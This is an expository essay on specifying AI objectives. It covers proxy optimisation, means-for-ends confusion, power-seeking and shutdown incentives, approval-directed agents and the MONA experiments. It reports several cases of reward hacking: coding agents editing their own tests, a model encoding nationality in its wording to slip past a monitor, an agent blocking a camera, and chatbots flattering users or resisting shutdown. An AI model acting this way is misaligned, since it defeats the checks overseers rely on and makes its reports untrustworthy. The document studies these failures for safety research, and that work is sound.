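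In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that large environments almost always satisfy this condition. They attribute the poor transfer to the learning algorithms used with the method, and report much better results using one algorithm to infer the reward and another to train the new agent. Their argument about large environments relies on random transition probabilities, under which almost any state can lead directly to any other, unlike in a maze. However, they also extend the analysis to cases where the positions of some obstacles are known.

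Another line of work achieves transfer without requiring state-only rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that a reward learned from one expert cannot be guaranteed to transfer exactly, even to slightly different environments, unless the class of possible rewards is restricted, for example to R(s). The alternative is to observe experts in two environments. The more the environments differ, the better the inferred reward transfers. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose the environment for each new demonstration. Their algorithm learned rewards that could depend on actions and transferred as well as those learned by the comparison methods, using up to five times fewer demonstrations.

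An objective transfers well if it separates what the expert wanted from how the expert happened to get it. Leaving actions out of the objective is a simple way to do this if the expert cared only about states. If the expert also cared about asking before borrowing a drill, a state-only reward can reflect that only if the state records whether the owner gave permission.

### Goods with a right amount

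The ant with a good objective still runs forwards as fast as it can, so the case against maximising needs a different basis. Schmer-Galunder (2026) bases one on anthropology and philosophy in *Culture in the Code*.

Schmer-Galunder criticises the assumption that once designers have specified a value precisely enough, an AI system should optimise for it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) takes roughly this approach, proposing to collect people's values and combine them into a target that developers can turn into an objective function. Schmer-Galunder accepts optimisation where it is clear what "better" means, as with a shorter route or a more accurate forecast, but objects to applying it to relationships, care or human flourishing.

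One of her reasons is that many values have what Aristotle called a proper measure, the right amount for a given person and situation. Courage, for example, is an appropriate response to real danger, and taking as many risks as possible is not more courageous. An agent that tries to maximise such a value will overshoot. When a value has a right amount, a description of a desired state can specify what counts as enough.

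She also gives a historical example from the political scientist James Scott. Eighteenth-century German foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the soil deteriorated without leaf litter and plant diversity, and the trees became more vulnerable to disease and storms. The damage became visible only after several generations.

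A defender of optimisation can answer that a maximiser does not have to want more of everything. Suppose a pot of soup needs 6 grams of salt. A designer can score x grams as

U(x) = −(x − 6)²

Six grams score 0, five grams score −1 and twenty grams score −196. A cooking robot that maximises U adds 6 grams and stops. The formula can also include the pot's size and the eater's tastes, so the right amount can vary with the situation. Similarly, if a robot vacuum cleaner loses a point for each move and clean squares stay clean, it maximises its score by doing nothing once it is sure the whole floor is clean.

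This answer refutes the claim that optimisation always assumes more of a good is better, because the score being maximised can peak at a moderate amount of that good. But someone has to know where the peak is. That is easy for soup, but Schmer-Galunder argues that deciding which of two outcomes better reflects human flourishing is a moral and political question, which no search procedure can settle. If the designers put the peak in the wrong place, the agent will aim for it just as precisely.

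Whether the agent stops also depends on how sure it is that the floor is clean. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has 95 steps left and may have missed a square. Cleaning the square would earn about a point in every remaining step, so a move that loses 1 point is worthwhile if the chance of finding dirt is above roughly 1 per cent. With 10,000 steps left, a chance of about 0.01 per cent is enough. A longer-lived robot therefore keeps checking when the chance of dirt is smaller, although the desired state of the floor is the same.

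A desired state, whether a setpoint or a range, therefore stops the optimising only if the agent treats reaching it as enough. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that AI will probably be easier to align with moral theories that involve maximising, but it also mentions work on agents that are indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. A robot of this kind might treat any amount of salt between 5 and 7 grams as equally good.

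Some of Schmer-Galunder's argument also counts against describing desired states. She cites the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's view that a person who receives a gift should reciprocate after a delay, because an immediate return would turn the gift into a transaction. Both people end up owning the same things either way, so the difference lies in how events unfold. She also fears that optimising for one conception of flourishing closes the question of what people should value. An agent that permanently preserved one description of the good life could close it too, even without maximising anything.

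The dumped dirt, the circling bicycle and the moved wall are reasons not to reward an agent for actions that usually lead to what the designer wants, but they don't give it a reason to stop once it has achieved enough. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that measures happiness by the number of smiling faces it perceives. That objective is about the state of the world, as a forester's timber yield is, and an agent can still push it too far. Only the idea of a right amount is a reason against maximising, and a designer who relies on it has to build an agent that stops at that amount.

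## What goes wrong when a capable agent maximises an outcome?

A capable agent can do more damage with a flawed objective than a less capable one can, because it is better at finding bad outcomes that score highly under that objective. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that loosens the safety thresholds of an energy grid. They ask how much a designer would have to tell such an agent before it could safely maximise its objective.

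### The information a safe objective needs

In this model, every outcome has a reward between −1 and 1 that reflects the designer's true wishes. The designer cannot write these wishes down in full, so they must give the agent a proxy reward in advance, without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

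Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average result of a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value is the best average result of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unconnected to the designer's wishes. If a superintelligent robot maximised a random function of its camera images, it would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world might look nothing like it does now.

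A result is catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold between these baselines. The analyst chooses the threshold, and if it is set at the top of the permitted range, any result worse than the contemporary value counts as catastrophic.

If the agent's average result reaches the threshold, their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy r̂ must carry about the true reward r*:

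I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V, b)

Here I is the information in bits and V is the safety threshold. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. To find the attainability p, take the best chance that a fully informed agent has of bringing about a given outcome, average it over the environments that might turn out to be the real one, and pick the outcome for which this average is highest. The remaining factor measures how far V lies above b:

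d(V, b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, this factor is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.33 million bits.

The multiplication by a million is easiest to see in a simple case that the paper also proves. A menu has a million pages, and one dish in a hundred is safe. The kitchen will serve dishes from only one page, and nobody knows which until the evening. The designer has to mark dishes in advance so that a guest who orders the highest-marked dish on the open page gets a safe one at least half the time. Raising the chance from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits for a single page, and the designer has to do this for every page.

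Still, 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. A designer who conveyed this information by judging which of two outcomes is better would need at least 2.3 million judgements, since each carries at most one bit. That is a lot of work for one person but a small dataset for AI training.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount of information by assuming much larger factors. For their coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify. Any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of safe alternatives. Specifying millions of alternatives at terabytes each would indeed be infeasible.

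The figure of a terabyte per outcome also assumes, however, that safe records are extremely rare. A designer only has to give enough information to pick out a safe record, not describe the whole record. If one record in a thousand were safe, ten bits would be enough. For the factor d to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe records might be that rare among all conceivable ones, because nearly all conceivable records are gibberish. But a designer could rule out gibberish in a sentence, unless each record has to be judged separately.

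### A hundred coin tosses

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so each outcome must be judged separately, and an agent that learns one outcome is good can't infer anything about the others.

Suppose the energy grid's records include the results of 100 coin tosses that the agent cannot influence. No agent can produce a particular complete record with a probability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. With the same threshold and baseline term as before, the minimum rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ bits, even though the results of the tosses don't matter to anyone.

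Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cluster. Records that differ only in the coin tosses belong to one cluster. If the agent can always reach that cluster, p is 1 and the minimum falls to 2.33 bits.

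They argue that the minimum would still be large. They consider environments without chance and assume that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cluster is then exactly as hard to reach as any single outcome in it, so the factor is again in the millions or billions.

The coin tosses do not fit this assumption. In an environment without chance, the coins land in one fixed sequence that the designer doesn't know. Only records with that sequence are attainable, but the cluster as a whole can be attainable whatever the sequence is. So the assumption fails for the kind of irrelevant detail that clustering should remove. The assumption is more plausible when the thing that varies also determines what is possible. For example, if a drug cannot cure a disease, no outcome in which it does is attainable, whatever the other details.

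One cluster that the agent can dependably reach is enough to lower the minimum, because p refers to the most attainable cluster. "The grid runs much as it does today" might be such a cluster, since an agent that does nothing would leave the grid that way. A low minimum doesn't prove that a short description is enough, because someone still has to define "much as it does today" so that a grid with hidden faults doesn't qualify. But the theorem gives no reason to think a short description is impossible, which matters to a designer who wants to keep a good state rather than find the best one.

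The theorem also assumes that the range of attainable outcomes is independent of the designer's preferences. This is doubtful if people like many things roughly as they are, because then we can partly infer what is good from what is possible.

These assumptions limit the numerical results more than the underlying worry. The theorem is about the amount of information, so it applies equally to a reward that engineers write by hand and one that a neural network learns from human feedback. Designers can patch any one failure after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

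### When less optimisation gives a better result

A poor proxy can still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues show this with the weaker agent mentioned earlier. The agent starts from policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and chooses each with probability proportional to e^(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly the agent pursues reward.

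Suppose there are 1,000 such policies. 500 of them are worth 0.4 and 499 are worth 0.6, and the proxy scores all 999 correctly. The last policy exploits a loophole, so its proxy reward is 1 even though it is worth 0.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.540 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.525 |
| 20 | 85.4% | 0.087 |
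| 30 | 99.7% | 0.002 |

When optimisation pressure is low, the agent mostly moves from fair policies to good ones, because there are so many good ones. As the pressure increases, the single loophole policy comes to outweigh all the others. The average proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so it can't be used to detect this shift.

The general result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, is that however tightly the information in the proxy is limited, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive amount of pressure, beats the contemporary value. The result requires that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. The proof uses a proxy that is a weak signal of the true reward mixed with random noise. A slight enough preference for policies that score well under this proxy improves the result on average.

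This proves that a suitable amount of pressure exists, but the gain may be tiny. Finding that amount in practice requires some evidence about the true reward, which the designer could not specify.

Developers commonly limit the pressure by penalising a system for moving far from a base policy, as they often do when they train a language model further by reinforcement learning, or by stopping the training early. Both methods also limit how much good the system can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that the proxy should also keep being updated while the agent works. The designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn about the designer's wishes from the environment. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate the idea with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that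 was aware of its uncertainty could have asked whether he meant food as well. The theorems only cover a proxy that the designer fixes in advance, so they don't show that such questions would be enough.

### Leaving something out

Midas's wish went wrong because it left out nearly everything he cared about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives with this flaw. In their model, the state of the world has several features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The agent's objective is a proxy for what people want, and it depends on only some of the features.

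Their basic result is that if the world settles into a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content to users. People care about the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose no feature can fall below 0, and diversity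 and wellbeing start out high.

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Content diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community wellbeing | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True total | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The optimisation helps at first, because revenue and quality start low and take little to raise. It then passes the best state and ends in a worse one than it started in. Someone who stopped watching midway would conclude that the proxy worked well.

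Their main theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes the world below that level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. The result does not depend on how the agent optimises.

Sven Neth, a philosopher, thinks this condition misses what makes proxies fail. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

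2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

True utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, x + y, but the proxy is happiness alone. An agent that maximises the proxy reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to log₂ 19, so true utility becomes about 4.25. If the world started with 3 of each feature, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off despite losing all beauty. The theorem's condition is met in both cases, but the theorem predicts harm only if the floors are low enough, and here they may not be.

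Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we squeeze true utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states, the agent behaves exactly as before and does the same damage, but the condition no longer holds.

He proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds when at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state. In the example, the best state has about 3.32 of each feature and a utility of 6.64, so the agent always falls short by about 2.4.

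Actual Balance is more demanding. It requires that the present state have an omitted feature above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor be worse than the present. The condition holds if the world starts with 3 of each feature, but not if it starts with 2 of each. Where it holds, an agent that maximises the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Neth compares this to a university department that maximises its publication count. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance.

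Neth's conditions better explain why a proxy fails, but they are also conditions on true utility, which the designer usually cannot measure. His results describe where the optimisation ends, but not how soon it becomes harmful, which depends on the route the agent takes. He cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that improvement followed by decline also occurs in a more realistic setting, with reinforcement learning and a simplified model of the reward.

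Both analyses assume that increasing any feature in the proxy always raises the score. An objective that treats a revenue of 6 and a quality of 6 as enough violates this assumption. These amounts use 72 of the 100 resource units, leaving 28 for diversity and wellbeing. The agent no longer has a reason to drive diversity and wellbeing to zero, though it has no reason to protect them either.

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss is to stop the agent from changing any feature that the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the agent must somehow hold constant many features that nobody has listed. Researchers pursue this idea with measures of side effects.

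The other remedy is to change the proxy as the work proceeds. The designer compares how much utility each feature adds for the resources it uses up, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call its sensitivity. In the recommendation example, revenue is much more sensitive than wellbeing at the start, because an extra unit of revenue uses far fewer resources. If the agent holds the other two features fixed and trades only between these two, both end up at 5 and the true total rises from 16 to 18. A second trade, between quality and diversity, brings those to 5 as well and the total to 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such trades between the most and least sensitive features converges to the best state, under some additional assumptions about utility and resources.

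Neth replies that this requires the designer to measure every feature and its sensitivity, and that a designer who could do so would hardly need a proxy. He more modestly suggests stopping the agent once things start to get worse, looking for a better proxy and trying again. For this to work, people would have to notice the decline, which is hard if the harm comes late or could have another cause. The agent would also have to let them switch it off.

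### Mistaking a means for an end

An objective can leave nothing out and still reward the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines proxies that reward a state for what it leads to. Its example has three states, which one can picture as a delivery robot's working day.

The robot waits at a depot, where a parcel has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each minute, so the average wait is 100 minutes. It then spends a minute on the road and a minute at the customer's door before returning to the depot. It scores 0 points for waiting, −1 for each minute on the road and 100 for each delivery. An average round takes 102 minutes and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 points a minute, the highest average the robot can achieve.

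Now suppose the company gives the robot 5 points for every minute on the road, perhaps because managers noticed that robots on the road are about to make deliveries. The proxy is otherwise correct. If the robot keeps delivering parcels, it earns 105 points a round, or 1.03 a minute. If it stays on the road forever, it earns 5 a minute. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore never reaches the customer, and its true reward is −1 a minute, the lowest possible.

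This result depends on the long wait. If a parcel arrived every 10 minutes on average, a round would take 12 minutes and earn 8.75 proxy points a minute, so the robot would keep delivering. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: the agent cannot often return to high-reward states, and it can remain in a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself.

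They describe the error as a confusion of reward with value. The value of a state includes the rewards that a good policy can expect to earn later. Being on the road has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 points above that of waiting, because a delivery is only a minute away. A proxy can be a mixture,

r̂ = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion. In the delivery example, the robot stays on the road for ever once β is slightly above 2 per cent. The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst possible result if the final reward is large enough and the average wait long enough. The proof applies only to this three-state example, and the authors leave a more general theorem to future work.

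The confusion can arise without an obvious mistake. In a common method of reward learning, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm infers rewards that would explain their choices. The algorithm assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. But a person may well prefer the clip that ends with the robot on the road because they expect a delivery to follow. Marklund and colleagues show that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and enough comparisons link all the states, the learned reward matches the value function up to a constant. With longer clips, it becomes a mixture of reward and value.

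A similar failure has occurred in experiments with video games. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, the agent kept moving left and right below a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect behind it.

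Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that learned to value these short periods of restraint might keep prompting them and never help the patient progress, since a cured patient would stop coming. The provider could correct this fault, but the same problem might then arise with another intermediate step.

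These failures count against the idea that an objective is safe as long as it describes a state, since "on the road" and "at the top of the ladder" are both states. A maintenance goal would do no better, because a robot told to always be on the road would meet it perfectly without delivering anything. The potential-based bonuses described earlier would avoid the problem because they reward a change in how promising the state is, so a robot that stays on the road would gain nothing from them after the first minute.

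### Why staying switched on is useful

An agent may also pursue a means because it really does serve the end. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", so a coffee robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody rewards it for survival. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops this argument mathematically. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions that depend on states make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Many environments in which somebody can switch the agent off have these symmetries.

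A small example shows the reasoning and why it matters what the objective depends on. A robot first chooses whether to switch itself off. At each of the next three steps, the command is either "left" or "right". If the robot is on, it moves to the room named in the command and sees that room. If it is off, the command has no effect and the robot sees only darkness.

Suppose we draw a random utility for each possible outcome, independently and from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the share of utility functions that favour staying on equals the share of outcomes that the agent can reach only by staying on.

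| What utility depends on | Results after switching off | Results after staying on | Share that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| History of observations | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| History of actions and observations | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The robot can end up switched off, in the left room or in the right room. If utility depends on this final state, two of the three possible results require the robot to stay on. If utility depends on everything the robot sees over three steps, staying on makes eight sequences possible, while switching off leads only to three steps of darkness. Over ten steps, staying on makes 1,024 sequences possible and switching off still leads to only one, and more than 99.9 per cent of utility functions favour staying on.

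The tendency disappears if utility also depends on the robot's commands. "Left, left, right" in the dark is then a different result from "right, right, left" in the dark, so switching off leaves as many possible results as staying on. Shah used the same freedom to construct a utility function for any behaviour. An agent whose utility may depend on its own actions has no general reason to seek power, although a particular utility function can still give it one.

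The percentages describe how many utility functions favour staying on, but developers do not pick utility functions at random. They may train a system to value obeying shutdown requests, or train it on long tasks that it can finish only if it keeps running. The counting argument also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy, which real systems do not always do.

An agent could also avoid shutdown because it confuses means with ends. Suppose people want an agent to shut down and therefore value each step it takes towards shutting down. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent that learns to treat these steps as rewarding in themselves might stay on to keep taking them.

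### Signs in current systems

Some current AI systems behave in ways that resemble these models. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests of their own programs to improve their results. A passed test is normally good evidence that a program works, but an agent that can edit the test can make it pass even when the program doesn't work. Neth cites studies in which language models exploited the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and hid it. He also attributes flattery and deception by chatbots to training on human feedback, because users tend to like flattering answers.

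The evidence on shutdown is less clear. Neth notes that some language models have resisted being switched off in experiments, but how much of this was role-play is uncertain. A model acting out a story about an AI in danger could behave the same way as one that resists shutdown so that it can finish its task, and the two problems would need different remedies.

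## What is gained and lost by judging actions instead?

An agent rewarded for results has a reason to try any method that produces them, including methods nobody foresaw. The coding agent that loosened an energy grid's safety thresholds did so because fewer outages earned more reward. If the engineers had instead scored each change by whether they approved of it, loosening a threshold would have earned reward only if it looked right to them. They also would not have had to specify in advance which of countless possible outcomes are good, the requirement that makes Marklund and colleagues' information bound so demanding. But they would have had to recognise a good change before seeing its results, and the agent would have had no reason to make a better change that they couldn't recognise as good.

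### Copying what people do

The simplest way to judge actions is to compare them with an expert's. In imitation learning, engineers record many situations s and the action a that the expert took in each. They then adjust the policy π to raise the sum of log π(a | s) over the record, which makes the expert's actions more probable. For the greenhouse controller, the record would consist of sensor readings and the head grower's settings. The crop doesn't appear in the score, so training doesn't reward the controller for discovering that heavy watering before picking adds weight. Large language models also begin with a form of imitation, in which developers train them to predict text that people wrote.

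Small mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the controller has a 1 per cent chance each hour of departing from the grower's practice. If it gets back on course at once, it makes about one wrong setting in 100 hours. But a wrong setting can bring the greenhouse into a condition the grower never let it reach, so the record contains no examples of what to do there. If the controller never recovers from its first mistake, it spends on average 37 of the 100 hours off course.

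The copy also inherits the expert's limits. If the grower overwaters the seedlings, so will the controller, and it couldn't learn from its score that drier soil works better.

### Asking what an overseer would approve of

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposes guiding an AI by a person's judgement instead of their example. Christiano imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, since Arthur mostly works from predictions. The imagined Hugh can therefore take hours over a decision that Arthur makes in a second, with help from assistants and powerful computers.

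Hugh may well think about consequences, and he should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to turn out better. The objective is still action-centred because the score depends on Hugh's judgement of the action, not on what happens afterwards. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the move that Hugh would rate highest, even if Arthur knows a better one. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by Hugh's ability as well as his own.

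How Hugh uses the scale also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by penalising needless caution only slightly. If turning back earns 0.995 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it isn't, its expected rating is just over 0.995, so Arthur turns back.

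Christiano expects such an agent to cope well with mistakes in its design. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will work carelessly, but he won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of what Hugh wants. Arbital's *Act based agents* adds that an agent needs only a very vague understanding of people to predict that its user would not approve of being killed. An agent that maximises a flawed outcome could understand this perfectly and still have no reason to act on it.

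### Grading the steps of an argument

Researchers first compared feedback on language models' actions with feedback on their results using mathematics problems. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained models on school-level word problems. Outcome feedback covered only whether the final answer was right, while process feedback covered each step of the reasoning. The two produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a learned reward that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and trained models to pick the best of many candidate solutions. A model trained on judgements of every step picked a correct solution for about 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for one trained on final answers.

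Later work qualified the idea that grading steps is enough. Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for ways to grade steps automatically. One method has a model complete the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This grade measures outcomes, so a faulty step scores well if the completions that follow it usually reach the right answer.

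*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found a second problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps, so an early step can still earn credit for making later steps easier to pass. In the paper's experiments, this led to reward hacking even though every step had its own grade.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent maximises the discounted return, which includes the rewards of all later steps. A MONA agent in state sᵢ chooses its action aᵢ to maximise only the score for that action:

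rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The first part of the name refers to leaving out future rewards, which means setting the discount factor γ to 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

The delivery robot that stayed on the road for ever shows why the two halves belong together. An overseer might score each action by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, measured relative to waiting at the depot. Staying on the road then scores about −1 + 97 = 96, and going on to the customer's door scores about −1 + 99 = 98. An agent that adds up these scores over time stays on the road, because that earns 96 a minute, while a full round with its long wait averages only about 3. An agent that compares only the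 scores for its next action goes to the door.

Farquhar and colleagues study multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has no incentive to influence anything beyond the present step. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

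### Three tests of MONA

The first two tests each had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In both, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first step.

In the programming test, the model read a problem, wrote ten test cases and then wrote a program. The test cases earned reward for being valid and correct, and the program earned reward for passing them. Nobody checked whether the test cases covered the problem well. Suppose thorough test cases earn 0.9 and the program then passes 60 per cent of them, totalling 1.5. Easy test cases also earn 0.9, but the program passes them all, totalling 1.9. Ordinary training therefore favours easy test cases, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer either kind.

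Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured scores than MONA but worse programs, as judged by high-quality tests that the model never saw. The set-up was somewhat artificial, since the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its choice of words. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with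 reservations. Its score rose higher than is possible without using nationality, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information, probably because Gemini already tended to avoid the subject, so the penalty can't have taught it to do that. The evidence is stronger for the other half of the claim, that ordinary training will lead a model to use a hidden channel between two steps if one is available.

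The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each move, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. There were two boxes, so the agent could block the camera's view with one and then push both in. The intended solution would earn 0.90 if it took 10 moves, while blocking the camera would earn 1.75 if it took 25.

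The researchers varied the horizon, which is how many moves ahead the agent was trained to look. With a horizon of one move and good approval, the agent pushed in one box and finished. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but even with large errors they found a horizon at which it did well without cheating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the contrast between MONA and ordinary training on this grid and begins to test approval that a model has learned.

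### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not basing approval on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The hidden signals came back, as the model being trained learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the text, and the fixed copy picked it up.

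They describe a range of alternatives. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves only steps that would help, which restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The overseer can instead judge how useful a step would be if the agent continued. This allows somewhat cleverer plans and is close to the method used in the main experiments. The overseer can also ask better forecasters, for example through a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan application and predict a high score without saying why. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and approves whatever scored well, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

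Judging actions instead sacrifices some performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move in their second game that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would have rated it poorly. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins really is good. In most real work, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may be exploiting an error in the reward. Training with MONA avoids the exploits but also loses the brilliant plans. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

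MONA also does not help prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model could have written a program that looks up the expected answers instead of computing them. The researchers argue that such tricks are often easier to spot if the designer makes each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

Competition may make developers unwilling to use such methods. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, argues that even a superintelligent agent doesn't have to pursue goals, but he thinks economic efficiency will probably favour agents that do. A commenter replied that the alternatives to goal-directed agents would also inherit the weaknesses of the people in charge, who can be corrupted or manipulated. Shah answered that any goal has to come from people too, and that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe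 is less efficient than it looks.

### Is a rated response an action or an outcome?

When developers train a chatbot from human feedback, people usually compare whole responses, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This objective is action-centred if the whole response counts as one action, but if each word counts as an action, the reward depends on the finished text, which is the outcome of those actions.

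As with the greenhouse rewards, whether a rater is judging an action or an outcome depends on what would change the score. If a user asks why a tomato plant is wilting, a rater who scores the answer by how convincing it is has judged an action, because the score stays the same even if the plant dies. A rater who waits two weeks and scores the answer by the plant's condition has judged an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the system receives a reward or a reply it could react to, so a single response is one step. They therefore treat flattery in a single response as single-step reward hacking, which MONA cannot prevent.

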